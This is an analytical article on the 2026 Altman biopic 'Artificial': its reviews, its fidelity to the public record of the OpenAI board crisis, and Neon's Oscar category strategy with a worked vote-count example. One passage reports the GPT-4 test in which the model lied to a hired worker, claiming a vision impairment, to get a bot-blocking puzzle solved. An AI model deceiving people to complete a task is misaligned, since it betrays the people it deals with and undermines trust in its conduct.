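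Artemyeva qualifies her praise, however, by saying that Garfield was luckier than Borisov because of the "phenomenon" of the man he is playing. Most viewers will already have some impression of Altman from the news, and they may use it to fill in what Rich left out. Some of the depth Artemyeva saw could have come from her own knowledge of Altman, and a viewer who had never heard of him might see less.

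### Reviews from London

The London critics, writing after the screening on 11 October, were just as favourable. Wales gave the film four stars out of five and considered it a return to form for Guadagnino, whose "After the Hunt" had disappointed her. Gohil called both lead performances extraordinary and complained mainly about the slow first half. Yorke, whose review appeared on 4 November, described Garfield as "never-better". She was tired of films about dangerous men and their ambitions, having counted four that season, but thought that Borisov and "especially" Garfield gave this one everything they had.

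London critics added little that New York critics had missed, but they confirmed the physical side of the performance. Wales's reservations deserve more attention than her four-star rating because she thought the film was unfair to Altman even though she liked it.

### Is it a caricature?

The Hollywood Reporter made the sharpest version of this charge, in an otherwise admiring article about the film's subject. mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026) quotes it at length. Garfield's Altman is "completely dishonest", always telling people how much he likes them while betraying them behind their backs, and he is a "flamboyant cipher to a sometimes-cartoonish degree". That description hardly fits the headline's word "nuanced". But The Hollywood Reporter did not present it as a failure, and suggested that Garfield was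 after "a different kind of spiritual truth".

The A.V. Club calls Altman a manipulative Bond villain in its subheading, and Adams writes of "elfin depravity". Artemyeva, by contrast, saw a convincing human being, and Gohil saw a contradictory man and couldn't decide what to think of him. Cheshire falls in between, finding the character partly realistic.

Critics have called Garfield's Altman "cartoonish" and a "cipher", which are different complaints. A cartoonish character has a few exaggerated traits that the audience understands immediately, while a cipher's motives stay hidden. If Bautista is right, Garfield's Altman never explains himself, whereas Bond villains tend to explain their plans at length. The critics who use these words have probably noticed the same combination of a showy manner and nothing visible behind it. Gohil found that intriguing, and The Hollywood Reporter found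 it somewhat excessive.

The broadness seems to come more from the film than from Garfield. Artemyeva, Wales and Cheshire all single out Barinholtz's Musk as the caricature and find more in Garfield's Altman. Artemyeva also blames the script for the film's crude moments and says explicitly that Garfield grounds his broad material.

### Is it too kind to Altman, or too harsh?

Wales thought the film was too harsh. She wrote that it "goes for the jugular", showing Altman in a bad light and Sutskever in a good one, and that the portraits may not be accurate. Her objection is more persuasive because she admitted that she is no fan of AI, so she had reason to enjoy the attack. Castillo agreed that Guadagnino and Rich are unkind to Altman, but she considered this a strength and thought it may explain why the film upset people at Amazon.

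Screen International's "toothless" is a complaint about a lack of insight into the makers of AI, so it doesn't have to conflict with Wales's view, though it appears to. A film can be unkind to a man without understanding him, and Wales herself says that the portrayals "aren't that deep". Both critics could be right about the script, which would then be hostile to Altman and show little curiosity about him.

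Cheshire thought the film took a probing approach to AI without condemning the people who produce it, and he found much of it an engaging and funny portrait of their world. He still left wondering whether anyone should want the planet's future in Altman's hands.

Altman's charm is a better reason to think the portrayal is too kind to him. Many critics said that "The Wolf of Wall Street" exposed its crooks, but Ryan has mixed feelings about it because he mostly saw people dancing on yachts. "Artificial" runs a similar risk. Viewers are supposed to see through Altman, but they spend much of the film enjoying his company and may leave liking him. Bautista comes close to admitting that he did. Still, the charm has to work on the audience to some extent, because if Garfield made Altman repellent from the start, Sutskever would look like an idiot for following him and the story wouldn't work.

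### Garfield and Borisov

Garfield plays the more famous character, but the story centers on Sutskever, according to critics in both cities. World of Reel had reported similar early reactions, which said Borisov's Sutskever carries the first half before attention shifts to Garfield. It also compares Sutskever to Eduardo Saverin, the trusting partner Garfield played in "The Social Network". In "Artificial", Garfield plays the ruthless partner.

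Rich wrote Sutskever, who cannot lie, as the opposite of Altman, who says whatever the moment requires. Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton dream of a machine like Pinocchio, a puppet that might become a real boy by being honest, good and useful. Altman himself would fail the test of honesty. When evidence emerges that ChatGPT has lied to complete a task, Sutskever insists on raising the alarm in public. His colleagues fear that this will cause a panic, but nobody panics.

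Cheshire calls Borisov's performance the film's most focused and realistic, and predicted it would deservedly receive the most praise. Castillo, who thinks Sutskever is the heart of the film, found an innocence in Borisov that gives the part more depth than his stoic face first suggests. Towards the end, Borisov reminded Wales of "Oppenheimer", the 2023 film about the physicist who led the making of the atomic bomb, because Borisov seems to be asking himself what he has done.

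Artemyeva disagrees almost completely. She thinks Borisov has only one trait to play, Sutskever's fixation on the task in front of him. She first compares the character to a milder Sheldon Cooper, the socially inept physicist in the sitcom "The Big Bang Theory", and later finds only an abstract idea of idealism in him. Bautista, who loved the film, also concedes that the awkward nerd is a stereotype.

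Artemyeva and Cheshire are partly judging different things. She says the script fails both the character and the actor, while Cheshire praises what Borisov does with the part. Borisov plays a man who cannot lie, so he has only one manner to show, and keeping that interesting for 140 minutes takes great concentration. Garfield can be a different person in every scene, which gives him more chances to impress, so some of the preference for him may be a preference for the role of Altman.

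Gohil complained that the first half is slow. Borisov carries that half, but its scenes also have to explain the science and introduce most of the characters, which would slow down any actor, so the complaint is not a good reason to rank Garfield above him. Gohil thought the film was at its best when the friendship between the two men complicates the argument about safety. On that view, neither performance would work nearly as well without the other, because the audience has to see Sutskever fall for Altman's charm and care that he does.

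### What the review scores measure

On 6 October Rotten Tomatoes gave "Artificial" a Tomatometer, the share of reviews it classes as positive, of 92% from 12 reviews. A day later Stern found the same percentage from 13. Each figure means that exactly one review was negative. By late November the Tomatometer was 95%. If that negative review still counted, the site must have had at least 19 reviews by then, since 18 positive reviews out of 19 rounds to 95% and 17 out of 18 rounds to 94%.

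The film had a Metascore of 75 and a Tomatometer of 95%. Metacritic converts each review to a mark out of 100 and takes a weighted average, so the strength of the praise matters. If twenty critics all gave a film 75 out of 100, its Metascore would be 75 but its Tomatometer would be 100%. The Guardian's three stars come to 60 and the Financial Times's four come to 80, but Rotten Tomatoes would normally class both as positive. The two scores together indicate that nearly every critic recommended the film, a good number of them with reservations.

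Both scores could still change, because many critics who do not attend festivals will review the film when it is released. The title of the November trailer, visible in Flickering Myth's report, advertises a release in select cinemas on Christmas Day and everywhere on 8 January.

Neither score measures Garfield's performance, because critics rate the film as a whole. Two critics could disagree about him and still give it the same three stars. Artemyeva praised his Altman, but her review would have lowered the film's score if either site counted it.

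## How the film's Altman compares with the public record

The film is closest to the record on Altman's honesty. Former colleagues have accused him under oath of lying to them, much as they do on screen. The record is divided on why he wants power and how seriously he takes the dangers of AI. Two of the most memorable details in the publicity, an armed bunker and a speech about falling countries, seem to be invented.

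The Hollywood Reporter, as quoted by mxdwn Movies, called the film's account of how the AI business grew "notably faithful, at times dutifully chronological". The film could still portray the people involved unfairly, even if it gets the order of events right.

### Honesty with colleagues

When the board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, it said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire him, gave some on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

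Musk's lawsuit produced more evidence about Altman. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of betraying the non-profit mission he had helped to pay for, and the case went to trial in California in spring 2026. In his deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. In video testimony shown to the jury, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a new model to go before the company's internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman's claim was true, she said no. She also described him saying one thing to one person and the opposite to another, which is almost exactly how Garfield plays him.

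Altman told the same jury that he considers himself honest and trustworthy. In a blog post that April, he had given a milder explanation, saying that he is "conflict-averse" and had handled the dispute with the old board badly. His explanation and Murati's could describe the same conduct. Someone who hates arguments may tell two colleagues what each wants to hear, and both will feel deceived when they learn what the other was told. The jury did not have to choose between the two explanations because it found that Musk had sued too late.

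The accusations are well documented, but Altman's intentions remain in dispute. The Hollywood Reporter saw the film's Altman as "completely dishonest," which goes further than the testimony does. Sutskever's memo is also weaker evidence than its length suggests, because he testified that most of its screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked some of the incidents with the people involved.

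The deposition also complicates the film's portrayal of Sutskever. Critics describe the character as an innocent who cannot lie and has no business sense. The real Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman, which took patience and a good deal of secrecy.

### Who led the chant

The retreat scene, with its burning effigy and chants of "Feel the AGI", draws on two real events. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that Sutskever had commissioned a wooden effigy of an AI that does not share human aims and burned it at a gathering of OpenAI's leaders. At the company's 2022 holiday party, he led the staff in chanting "Feel the AGI", his catchphrase.

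In the film, Altman gets everyone chanting, according to the Pajiba review. If the critics describe the scene correctly, Rich and Guadagnino have given Altman what was Sutskever's most fervent habit, and made Sutskever the one doubter in a cult that Altman leads. The real Sutskever was at least as much of a believer as anyone at OpenAI. This supports Wales's suspicion that the film flatters Sutskever at Altman's expense.

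The scene in which ChatGPT lies to complete a task also has a likely source in OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The report describes a test by outside researchers in which the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. As in the film, the lie caused no panic.

### His motives

The final trailer, released on Wednesday 18 November (Gil, 2026, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Get Roasted in New 'Artificial' Trailer*), presents Altman as a salesman. Strange (2026), in *Sam Altman Can’t Stop Lying in the Explosive Final Trailer for ‘Artificial’*, describes a scene in which Altman protests that he is no scientist, and thinks the trailer is meant to counter the idea that he is an AI engineer. This is fair, since Altman never finished his computer science degree and other people designed OpenAI's models.

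But the portrayal of Altman as a salesman is incomplete. The Financial Times complained that Garfield "lacks a certain spooky visionary vibe", and Dellinger (2026), who quotes the remark in *The Reviews Are In*, wonders whether the lack is deliberate. The real Altman was writing about superhuman AI in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed and long before the subject was fashionable, so he did not simply attach himself to other people's enthusiasm.

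Money is not an obvious motive either. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and ran it because he loved the work. Power is harder to rule out. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, he said he expected the road to AGI to be "a giant power struggle". This was a prediction, but a man who believes it has good reason to want to be in charge. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and chose Altman to run it, told The New Yorker in 2016 that Altman was "extremely good at becoming powerful".

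None of this shows whether Altman wants power for its own sake or because he distrusts everyone else with it. Some critics found Garfield's Altman unreadable on this point, but the public record is not much clearer.

### The dangers of AI

The film's Altman barely listens to warnings. In the final trailer, he plays Candy Crush on his phone while his team begs him to take safety more seriously. IndieWire, which Dellinger quotes, described his "frighteningly blasé attitude toward replacing mankind with computers". Castillo's review for The A.V. Club describes a man who has bet everything on speed over safety and pushes OpenAI to grow at the expense of its founding ideals.

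The Candy Crush game has no known source, and Altman's public statements about AI have been far from blasé. In that 2015 blog post he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2025) reported that he agreed with almost all the doubts the podcaster Theo Von raised about AI in July 2025, though he was still hopeful about its future. Two months later the broadcaster Tucker Carlson interviewed him, and Roytburg (2025) took the headline *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’* from his answer. Garfield wondered this October how such a leader sleeps at night, a question Altman had addressed in that interview a year earlier.

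Voicing worries is easy, however, and Altman's critics object to his actions. Murati's testimony about the safety board is the best evidence for the film's version. Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's long-term safety team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

The only outside review of the firing reached a different conclusion about its cause. OpenAI's new board appointed a committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, the firing resulted from a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's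 conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had fired him hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to answer their concerns.

If WilmerHale was right, the film simplifies the story by building from an argument about safety to the boardroom fight. But trust and safety are hard to separate here, because the falsehood Murati described was about a safety review. A director who heard of it could have worried about both. OpenAI also released only its own summary of the investigation, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed incidents like that one.

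### How he got his job back

Altman told The Verge at the end of November 2023 that some OpenAI board members had called him the morning after the firing to ask whether he would discuss returning. He said his first reaction was defiance, because he was hurt and angry, but that he then came round to the idea.

The film's Altman fights to get his job back. Critics describe a confrontation in which he faces Sutskever and the rest of the board with the company behind him. *I Just Saw the Forbidden Sam Altman Movie* (Strange, 2026) reports from a Manhattan screening on 19 November, where Garfield said he had been looking to play a leader who won, having lost as Saverin. Altman's return and the staff's support for him are documented. How hard he pushed to return is less clear, though he was negotiating at the office within two days of his firing, which does not suggest much reluctance.

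The staff also had reasons for loyalty unrelated to Altman's charm. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Murati's support for his return is also hard to fit into a story about a cult, since she had supplied much of the evidence against him and backed him because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart without him.

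### The bunker and the falling countries

In Neon's September teaser, Altman walks through underground corridors lined with automatic weapons. Esquire Singapore's *The Artificial Teaser Is Like The Social Network Meets Ex Machina* mentions tunnels, terraria and a gun locker. The real Altman denied this detail, telling Vanity Fair, "There's no bunker with firearms on the wall" (summarised in Stern, 2026, *Sam Altman Reacts to Andrew Garfield's 'Artificial' Imitation*). He admitted to a "survivalist mindset", however, and said that his ranch could survive off the grid.

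The armoury appears to be invented, but the filmmakers were exaggerating an interest that Altman has described himself. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. Talking to Von in 2025, he acknowledged having heavily reinforced concrete basements but would not call them a bunker.

Garfield's speech over these images includes the lines "Countries will fall" and "Industries are gonna collapse". PinkNews printed a fuller version, in which Altman is excited that he and his colleagues will get to "shepherd people into this new world". Reports on the teaser quote the speech as dialogue, and none traces it to anything the real Altman said.

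Altman has made milder predictions about industries, but he does not appear to have predicted that countries will fall. In a June 2025 essay he wrote of "whole classes of jobs going away", and the next month he told a Federal Reserve conference that AI would eliminate customer-support work. In the essay, he immediately went on to argue that the world would get so much richer that it could consider policies it had never been able to afford. The teaser keeps the upheaval and his excitement but leaves out the reason he gives for being excited, so he seems to look forward to the collapse.

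### Responses from the people portrayed

After seeing the trailer, Altman told Vanity Fair, "I don't think they're going for accuracy." He said the filmmakers were trying to make a good movie and might succeed, but he expected them to get only his walk right.

Altman also denied any part in Amazon's decision to drop the film. *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon's Decision* (Welch, 2026) quotes him as saying that he never spoke to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, about it. He told Vanity Fair that he knew of nobody else who had approached the company. There is no evidence against him, but his denial does little to settle why Amazon withdrew, because its executives could have realized without hearing from him that the film might annoy him.

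OpenAI's only reported comment supports Altman's account of the wave (The Express Tribune, *Andrew Garfield denies meeting Sam Altman during ‘Artificial’ filming despite CEO’s claims*, 2026). Musk, Sutskever, Murati, Brockman and Hinton do not appear to have commented publicly on the film.

### Real names and invented scenes

Any film about these events has to invent dialogue, because nobody recorded most of the conversations. It also has to fit twenty years into 140 minutes, so it may have to combine many meetings into one dinner. Aaron Sorkin defended such liberties when he wrote "The Social Network", telling New York magazine in 2010 that he wanted to be faithful to storytelling rather than to the truth. Strange makes a similar case for "Artificial", which he calls "all too truthful" about how start-ups and their investors behave.

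Strange's praise for Garfield is less helpful to that case. He admires the performance for capturing "what we *think* we know, and have definitely heard" about Altman. That makes it faithful to Altman's reputation, which newspapers, rivals and now trailers have shaped, so it may repeat any mistakes in that reputation.

Viewers absorb such mistakes. In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist Andrew Butler and colleagues had students read accurate texts about historical events and watch clips from feature films that contradicted the texts on some points. A week later, the students often gave the film's version when asked what the text had said. Warning them about the specific error substantially reduced the effect, but few people who see the film on Christmas Day will have been told what Rich made up. Most won't have read the testimony either, so they will have less to compare the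 film with than the students did.

Altman's remark about the walk is a politer version of Mark Zuckerberg's complaint in 2010 that "The Social Network" got his shirts and fleeces exactly right but his reasons for starting Facebook wrong. Accurate clothes and gestures may even make the problem worse, because an audience that recognises the walk has more reason to believe the conversation that follows.

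Semafor's technology editor made a different objection in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama* (Albergotti, 2026). He argued that turning a great start-up story into a Bond film without James Bond makes it less interesting than what happened. He was judging only the teaser, and critics who saw the whole film found it funnier and closer to events. His objection still applies to the bunker, which is less interesting than Altman negotiating for his old job while wearing a visitor's badge.

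Of the filmmakers, Garfield has said most clearly that the character is an interpretation and "not him". This is honest, but it fits poorly with how others have presented the film. Dennis Lim, the New York festival's programming chief, introduced the premiere by telling the audience that people need to understand "how we got here" and that the film would show them. The film also uses real names, and Garfield copied Altman's walk closely enough to satisfy one of Altman's brothers. Rich could have avoided the problem by inventing a company and its chief executive, but far fewer people would want to see that film.

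## Why Garfield is entered as a supporting actor

Neon, the film's distributor, is promoting Garfield for Best Supporting Actor and Borisov for Best Actor, although Garfield plays the more famous man and Neon named him first when it bought the film. Neon's choice is only a recommendation. The actors who vote on the nominations decide whether a role is leading or supporting, and they could still nominate Garfield for Best Actor.

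Variety reported Neon's awards plan within a day of the New York premiere, and the Russian film site Фильм Про relayed the details in *Юра Борисов — в главной категории* ("Yura Borisov in the lead category"). Neon is entering Garfield and Rylance for Best Supporting Actor and Barbaro for Best Supporting Actress. It also plans to campaign for Best Picture, Guadagnino's direction, Rich's screenplay and all the technical categories. Российская газета's *Юра Борисов снова будет выдвигаться на "Оскар"* (2026), also citing Variety, likewise lists Garfield as a supporting actor and Borisov as a lead.

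### Who decides the category

The Actors Branch of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences chooses the Oscar nominees for acting. Under the Academy's (2025) full rules for the previous ceremony, the choice between leading and supporting roles is made "individually by members of the branch at the time of balloting". The changes for the coming ceremony, announced in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), do not alter that provision.

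Neon had until 12 November to file an online form with the film's full credits, signed by its producers. The Academy uses these forms to compile a Reminder List of eligible films, with up to ten actors and ten actresses for each, and ignores nominating votes for anything not on the list. This year a role must also appear in the film's legal billing, and a human must demonstrably have performed it. The form only makes Garfield eligible for votes. Neon uses screenings and advertisements to tell voters which category it prefers for him.

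Voters sometimes ignore this advice. In the 2008 season, Kate Winslet's campaign promoted her as a supporting actress for "The Reader", but the branch nominated her as a lead and she won. Warner Bros. campaigned for LaKeith Stanfield as the lead of "Judas and the Black Messiah" (2021), but voters nominated him for supporting actor alongside his co-star Daniel Kaluuya.

### How the nominations are counted

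Each member of the branch ranks up to five performances in each of the four acting categories. To be nominated, a performance has to reach a quota. The Academy's rules mention only "the required number of votes", but awards reporters, notably Steve Pond, have explained the formula for years. For five places it is:

quota = (number of ballots ÷ 6, ignoring any fraction) + 1

If 600 people vote, the quota is 101. Six performances with 101 votes each would need 606 ballots, so no more than five can reach the quota. The Actors Branch has well over a thousand members, and if 1,200 of them voted, the quota would be 201.

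Here is an invented example with 600 ballots for Best Supporting Actor. X is an actor whom some voters consider a lead.

| Performance | First choices | After F's 50 ballots move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 115 | 115 | Nominated at the first count |
| B | 105 | 105 | Nominated at the first count |
| C | 95 | 105 | Nominated at the second count |
| D | 85 | 90 | Takes the fifth place |
| E | 80 | 80 | Eliminated |
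| X | 70 | 105 | Nominated at the second count |
| F | 50 | – | Eliminated |

A and B pass the quota of 101 on first choices alone. F is last, so the accountants remove F and pass each of F's 50 ballots to the next performance on it that is still in contention. Ten go to C, five to D and 35 to X, which takes C and X over the quota. That leaves one place, which D takes because E has fewer votes. X started in sixth place and got in because most of F's supporters ranked him second.

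If a performance beats the quota by a fifth or more, its ballots also pass to their next choices at a reduced value, so that its supporters do not waste votes on someone who already has enough. In this example, that would take at least 122 first choices, and nobody has that many.

If another 45 members put X first for Best Actor, he would still be nominated for supporting, since 45 is well below the quota of 101. The Academy counts both categories at the same time and places him in the one where he reaches the quota first. If he reached both quotas at the same moment, he would go where he had the larger percentage of the votes. The Academy no longer allows two nominations for one performance, which Barry Fitzgerald received for "Going My Way" (1944) before the rules changed.

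The Academy doesn't add the two totals together, which is the main danger for an actor like X. If only five of F's ballots had gone to him and the rest to C, D and E, he would have had only 75 and been eliminated next. Yet 115 members had put him first in one category or the other, which would have been enough if they had agreed on the category. So a distributor has good reason to pick a category early and repeat it in every advertisement, even if the choice is debatable.

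### How the final vote differs

Once the nominations are out, nobody can move Garfield to another category. All voting members, including editors, composers and publicists as well as actors, then choose the winners. The Academy has more than 11,000 members, though not all can vote. Its rules permit either a ranked count or a simple plurality, but in practice it uses ranking only for Best Picture. For the acting awards, each member picks one nominee and the one with the most votes wins. If 8,000 people voted and the five nominees were almost tied, 1,601 votes could be enough to win.

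Two actors from the same film therefore hurt each other's chances more in the final vote than in the nominations. A member who admires both Borisov and Garfield could rank them first and second on a nominating ballot, and if Borisov were eliminated, the vote would pass to Garfield. On the final ballot, the same member could vote for only one of them.

The problem is easy to exaggerate, though. F. Murray Abraham won Best Actor for "Amadeus" (1984), the last film with two nominees in that category. And Neon still has Garfield competing against a castmate, Rylance, who has won the supporting award before.

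### Is Altman a leading role?

"Artificial" has not opened yet, and nobody appears to have published screen times for it. Early reactions, read very literally, suggest that Borisov carries the first half without Garfield. If so, and if Garfield is in every scene of the second half, he is on screen for 70 of the film's 140 minutes, though the true figure could be well above or below this. Screen time alone does not determine whether a role is leading or supporting, since Anthony Hopkins won Best Actor for "The Silence of the Lambs" with less than 25 minutes on screen.

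The case for entering Garfield as a supporting actor is that the film tells Sutskever's story. It follows Sutskever from his teens, and Altman arrives late. Castillo's review for The A.V. Club calls Altman Sutskever's "loudest supporter", which defines him by what he does for someone else. Likewise, in the synopsis in *Andrew Garfield to Receive Spotlight Award, Actor, for 'Artificial'* (Norica P., 2026), Altman and Musk race to join a vision that other people already have. Altman also hides his motives, which is more common in an antagonist than in a protagonist.

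But the point-of-view test has exceptions. "The Last King of Scotland" (2006) follows a naive young doctor who is charmed by the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin and realizes too late what kind of man he is serving. Forest Whitaker won Best Actor for playing Amin, while James McAvoy, who played the doctor, received a supporting nomination at the BAFTAs. "Artificial" has a similar structure, but Neon has entered Garfield as a supporting actor and the actor playing the point-of-view character as the lead.

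Much of the writing about the film also treats Altman as its subject. The summary of Zacharek's review in Time calls it a "portrait of Sam Altman", and Screen Daily describes it as a drama about his firing and rehiring. Castillo herself thinks the film is meant to correct the record about Altman and examine the cult of personality around men like him. Gohil and the Financial Times's Rapold both wrote of its "lead performances", in the plural. When Amazon still had the film, TheWrap's *Monica Barbaro Officially Joins Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' at Amazon MGM* described the cast as "led by" Garfield and Borisov.

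The billing order is weak evidence of whether Garfield's role is a lead. Neon's June announcement, carried by Celluloid Junkie, lists him first, but it also lists Barbaro (Murati) and Rylance (Hinton) ahead of Borisov (Sutskever), and nobody argues that Murati or Hinton is a bigger part than Sutskever. The order probably reflects fame or contracts. Inquisitr's *Ike Barinholtz jokes he will vomit over AI questions* (2026) reports that IndieWire gave its ensemble award to Garfield, Borisov, Barbaro and Barinholtz on 3 December. That doesn't help much either, because an ensemble can include one lead, two or none.

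Garfield looks like a co-lead who arrives late. Sutskever is the protagonist, but Altman is essential to the story once he appears, and the climax is the fight over his job. Voters could reasonably put Garfield in either category. Published screen times could change this assessment, particularly if Altman is absent for most of the first hour.

### Precedents and motives

Awards writers call it "category fraud" when a distributor promotes a leading performance as a supporting one. The phrase is too strong, since no rule forbids the practice, which is decades old. Al Pacino received a supporting nomination for "The Godfather" (1972), although the film centres on his character's transformation.

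The best-known recent case is Kieran Culkin's win for "A Real Pain" at the 2025 Oscars. Culkin and Jesse Eisenberg play cousins travelling through Poland, and The Bradley Scout, a student newspaper, puts Culkin on screen for nearly 65 per cent of the film. Outlook India's *Oscars 2026* quotes Michael Schulman, who covers the awards for The New Yorker, calling both Culkin and that year's supporting actress winner, Zoe Saldaña, co-leads. No Film School's *Category Fraud Explained* complains that such placements squeeze out true supporting actors. Its examples include Yura Borisov in "Anora", though he was nominated that year and lost to Culkin. Two years later, Borisov is the declared lead of "Artificial" and Garfield is entered as a supporting actor.

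Garfield also ran as a supporting actor in 2021, when Searchlight Pictures promoted him in that category for "The Eyes of Tammy Faye", in which he played Jim Bakker opposite Jessica Chastain. According to a Variety item reproduced on IMDb, the aim was to avoid split votes and leave room for two acting nominations. He was nominated that season for "tick, tick... BOOM!" but not for playing Bakker.

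Garfield might have a similar overlap this year if "The Uprising", in which he also has a leading role, is eligible. Until now, an actor could receive only one nomination in a category, even if several performances had enough votes. The Academy has dropped that limit, which LatestLY, citing Variety, expects to weaken one motive for category fraud. Garfield could now be nominated twice for Best Actor, though his two performances would still compete for places on the same ballots. Neither Russian report of Neon's plan mentions "The Uprising".

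Neon does not seem to have given a public reason for the placement. Фильм Про lists the categories without explaining them. Commentators usually suspect the motives Variety described in 2021, along with a wish to avoid the tougher competition among leads. Both would make sense here. Separate categories give "Artificial" a chance at two acting awards without asking anyone to choose between its two main actors. By late November, Variety was projecting Garfield to win his category, according to Lainey (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino's Artificial is now in the top ten for Best Picture*. That projection doesn't prove why Neon chose the category in October.

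Those motives explain why Neon would enter the two men in separate categories, but they explain less well why it made Borisov the lead. Neon could also have separated them by running Garfield for Best Actor, where he has two previous nominations, and Borisov for supporting actor, where he has one. Most viewers would have accepted that, since Garfield is the star and plays the better-known man. Neon may have thought Garfield had a better chance of winning in the supporting race. But the simplest reason for putting the less famous actor in the more prestigious category is that Sutskever is the main character.

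## The Oscar race from October to early December 2026

In September 2026 Garfield was an outsider for Best Supporting Actor, but by late November Variety projected that he would win. The season's first votes have been less encouraging. The Critics Choice Association nominated him on 4 December, but three other groups had already given their supporting prizes to someone else that week. "Artificial" is also absent from two lists of the year's ten best films.

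### September and the New York premiere

Oscar forecasts, in which journalists and websites rank the likely nominees and winners, start months before most of the films come out. In September, forecasters knew little about "Artificial" beyond a teaser, its famous cast and Neon's record at the Oscars. Lainey recalls that Garfield was then outside the top five for Best Supporting Actor. The category has five nominees, so he was not expected to be nominated.

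Paul Giamatti and Sam Rockwell were the early favourites for Best Supporting Actor. Forecasters who had not yet seen their new films could point to the directors' earlier ones. Giamatti is in "The Debut", directed by Jesse Eisenberg, and Kieran Culkin won the award for Eisenberg's previous film, "A Real Pain". Rockwell is in "Wild Horse Nine", directed by Martin McDonagh, and won the award himself for McDonagh's "Three Billboards Outside Ebbing, Missouri" (2017).

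Garfield's Oscar prospects improved quickly after the premiere on 5 October. By nine the next morning, Cierro had told Brazilian readers that this might be his best chance yet of a first Oscar, after two nominations without a win. Cierro based this on a handful of enthusiastic posts from people who had just left the screening. David Canfield of The Hollywood Reporter, quoted by Geo News, called the performance "mesmerizing, strange and terrifyingly seductive". Variety reported within a day that Neon would enter Garfield as a supporting actor, so forecasters knew which category to put him in.

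On 17 October, Starner (2026) wrote in *2027 Oscars Best Supporting Actor Predictions* that some of the most likely contenders were long overdue for recognition. Voters sometimes reward a career along with a performance, so being overdue can help an actor. Garfield has no special claim to being overdue this year, since Giamatti also has two nominations and no win and is sixteen years older.

### The London red carpet

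When Garfield arrived for the London gala on 11 October, before the audience had seen the film, Variety asked him about the Oscar talk that had started in New York the week before. The Express Tribune's *Andrew Garfield responds to Oscar buzz for Sam Altman film 'Artificial'* (2026) connects the speculation with the film's enthusiastic reception in London. That can't be right, because the applause that Geo News describes came when the credits rolled, a couple of hours after he arrived.

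Garfield replied that he was learning with age that people have "no control" over things outside themselves, and said he felt "really, really proud of this film". According to Geo News, he also said the shoot had been very intense and that he was flattered people were speaking so kindly about the film.

A sensible actor says something like this in October, because looking eager for an Oscar puts voters off, but it is only partly true. Garfield can't control how people vote, but in November he went to the lunches, screenings and galas where Neon tries to influence them.

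Borisov, whom Neon is promoting for Best Actor, sounded more surprised. "It's a miracle!" he said, and The Express Tribune reports that he considered the outcome unpredictable. He might have meant his own prospects, though he had already been through an Oscar race two years earlier with "Anora", or just as well the film's. Less than four months before the London gala, "Artificial" had no distributor, and its release in 2026 was uncertain.

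### Neon's campaign

Most of the visible campaign so far took place over eight days in November. The Palm Springs festival announced an award for Garfield on the 13th, and the final trailer came out on the 18th. On the 19th, Neon released new poster art and Garfield spoke at a screening in Manhattan. On the 20th, Neon held a screening and lunch at 10Cubed, a New York venue, where Garfield, Barbaro, Guadagnino and Simon Rich met celebrities and people from the industry. Lainey, who published photographs of the lunch, does not list Borisov among the guests.

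Voters have dozens of films to watch, and distributors hold events like this to get them to prioritize theirs. A voter who has chatted with Garfield over lunch may well remember to watch the film, though they probably won't vote for him out of politeness.

Neon posted the poster art with the question "What is the image of the future that you see?" and credited the design studio Gravillis Inc. and the artist Mike Thompson under the words "Art made by humans". Lainey thought it was superb, and it was certainly shrewd, because many Academy members are writers, designers, composers and actors who worry that AI will take their work. Neon is inviting them to see a vote for "Artificial" as a small vote for themselves. But voters who respond to this appeal may reward the screenplay or the film instead of Garfield.

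The trailer did more for Garfield personally. Lainey says many people were sold on the performance when they saw Altman hold a matcha drink and do something "diabolical" with his mouth.

### What the Palm Springs award means

The Palm Springs International Film Awards will give Garfield their Spotlight Award, Actor, for "Artificial" on 7 January. The award is an honour, not a competitive prize, and the festival chooses the recipient and announces his name about two months ahead. The festival gets a film star at its gala, while Neon gets a speech in front of an industry audience just before Oscar voting begins and a flattering statement from the chairman, Nachhattar Singh Chandi, who praised Garfield for capturing "one of the most polarizing figures of the twenty-first century".

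Norica P. notes that four earlier recipients of the award, Timothée Chalamet, Bryan Cranston, Brendan Fraser and Colman Domingo, were later nominated for the Best Actor Oscar for the same films. Fraser won the Oscar. Garfield received the award for "Hacksaw Ridge" and got his first Oscar nomination soon afterwards.

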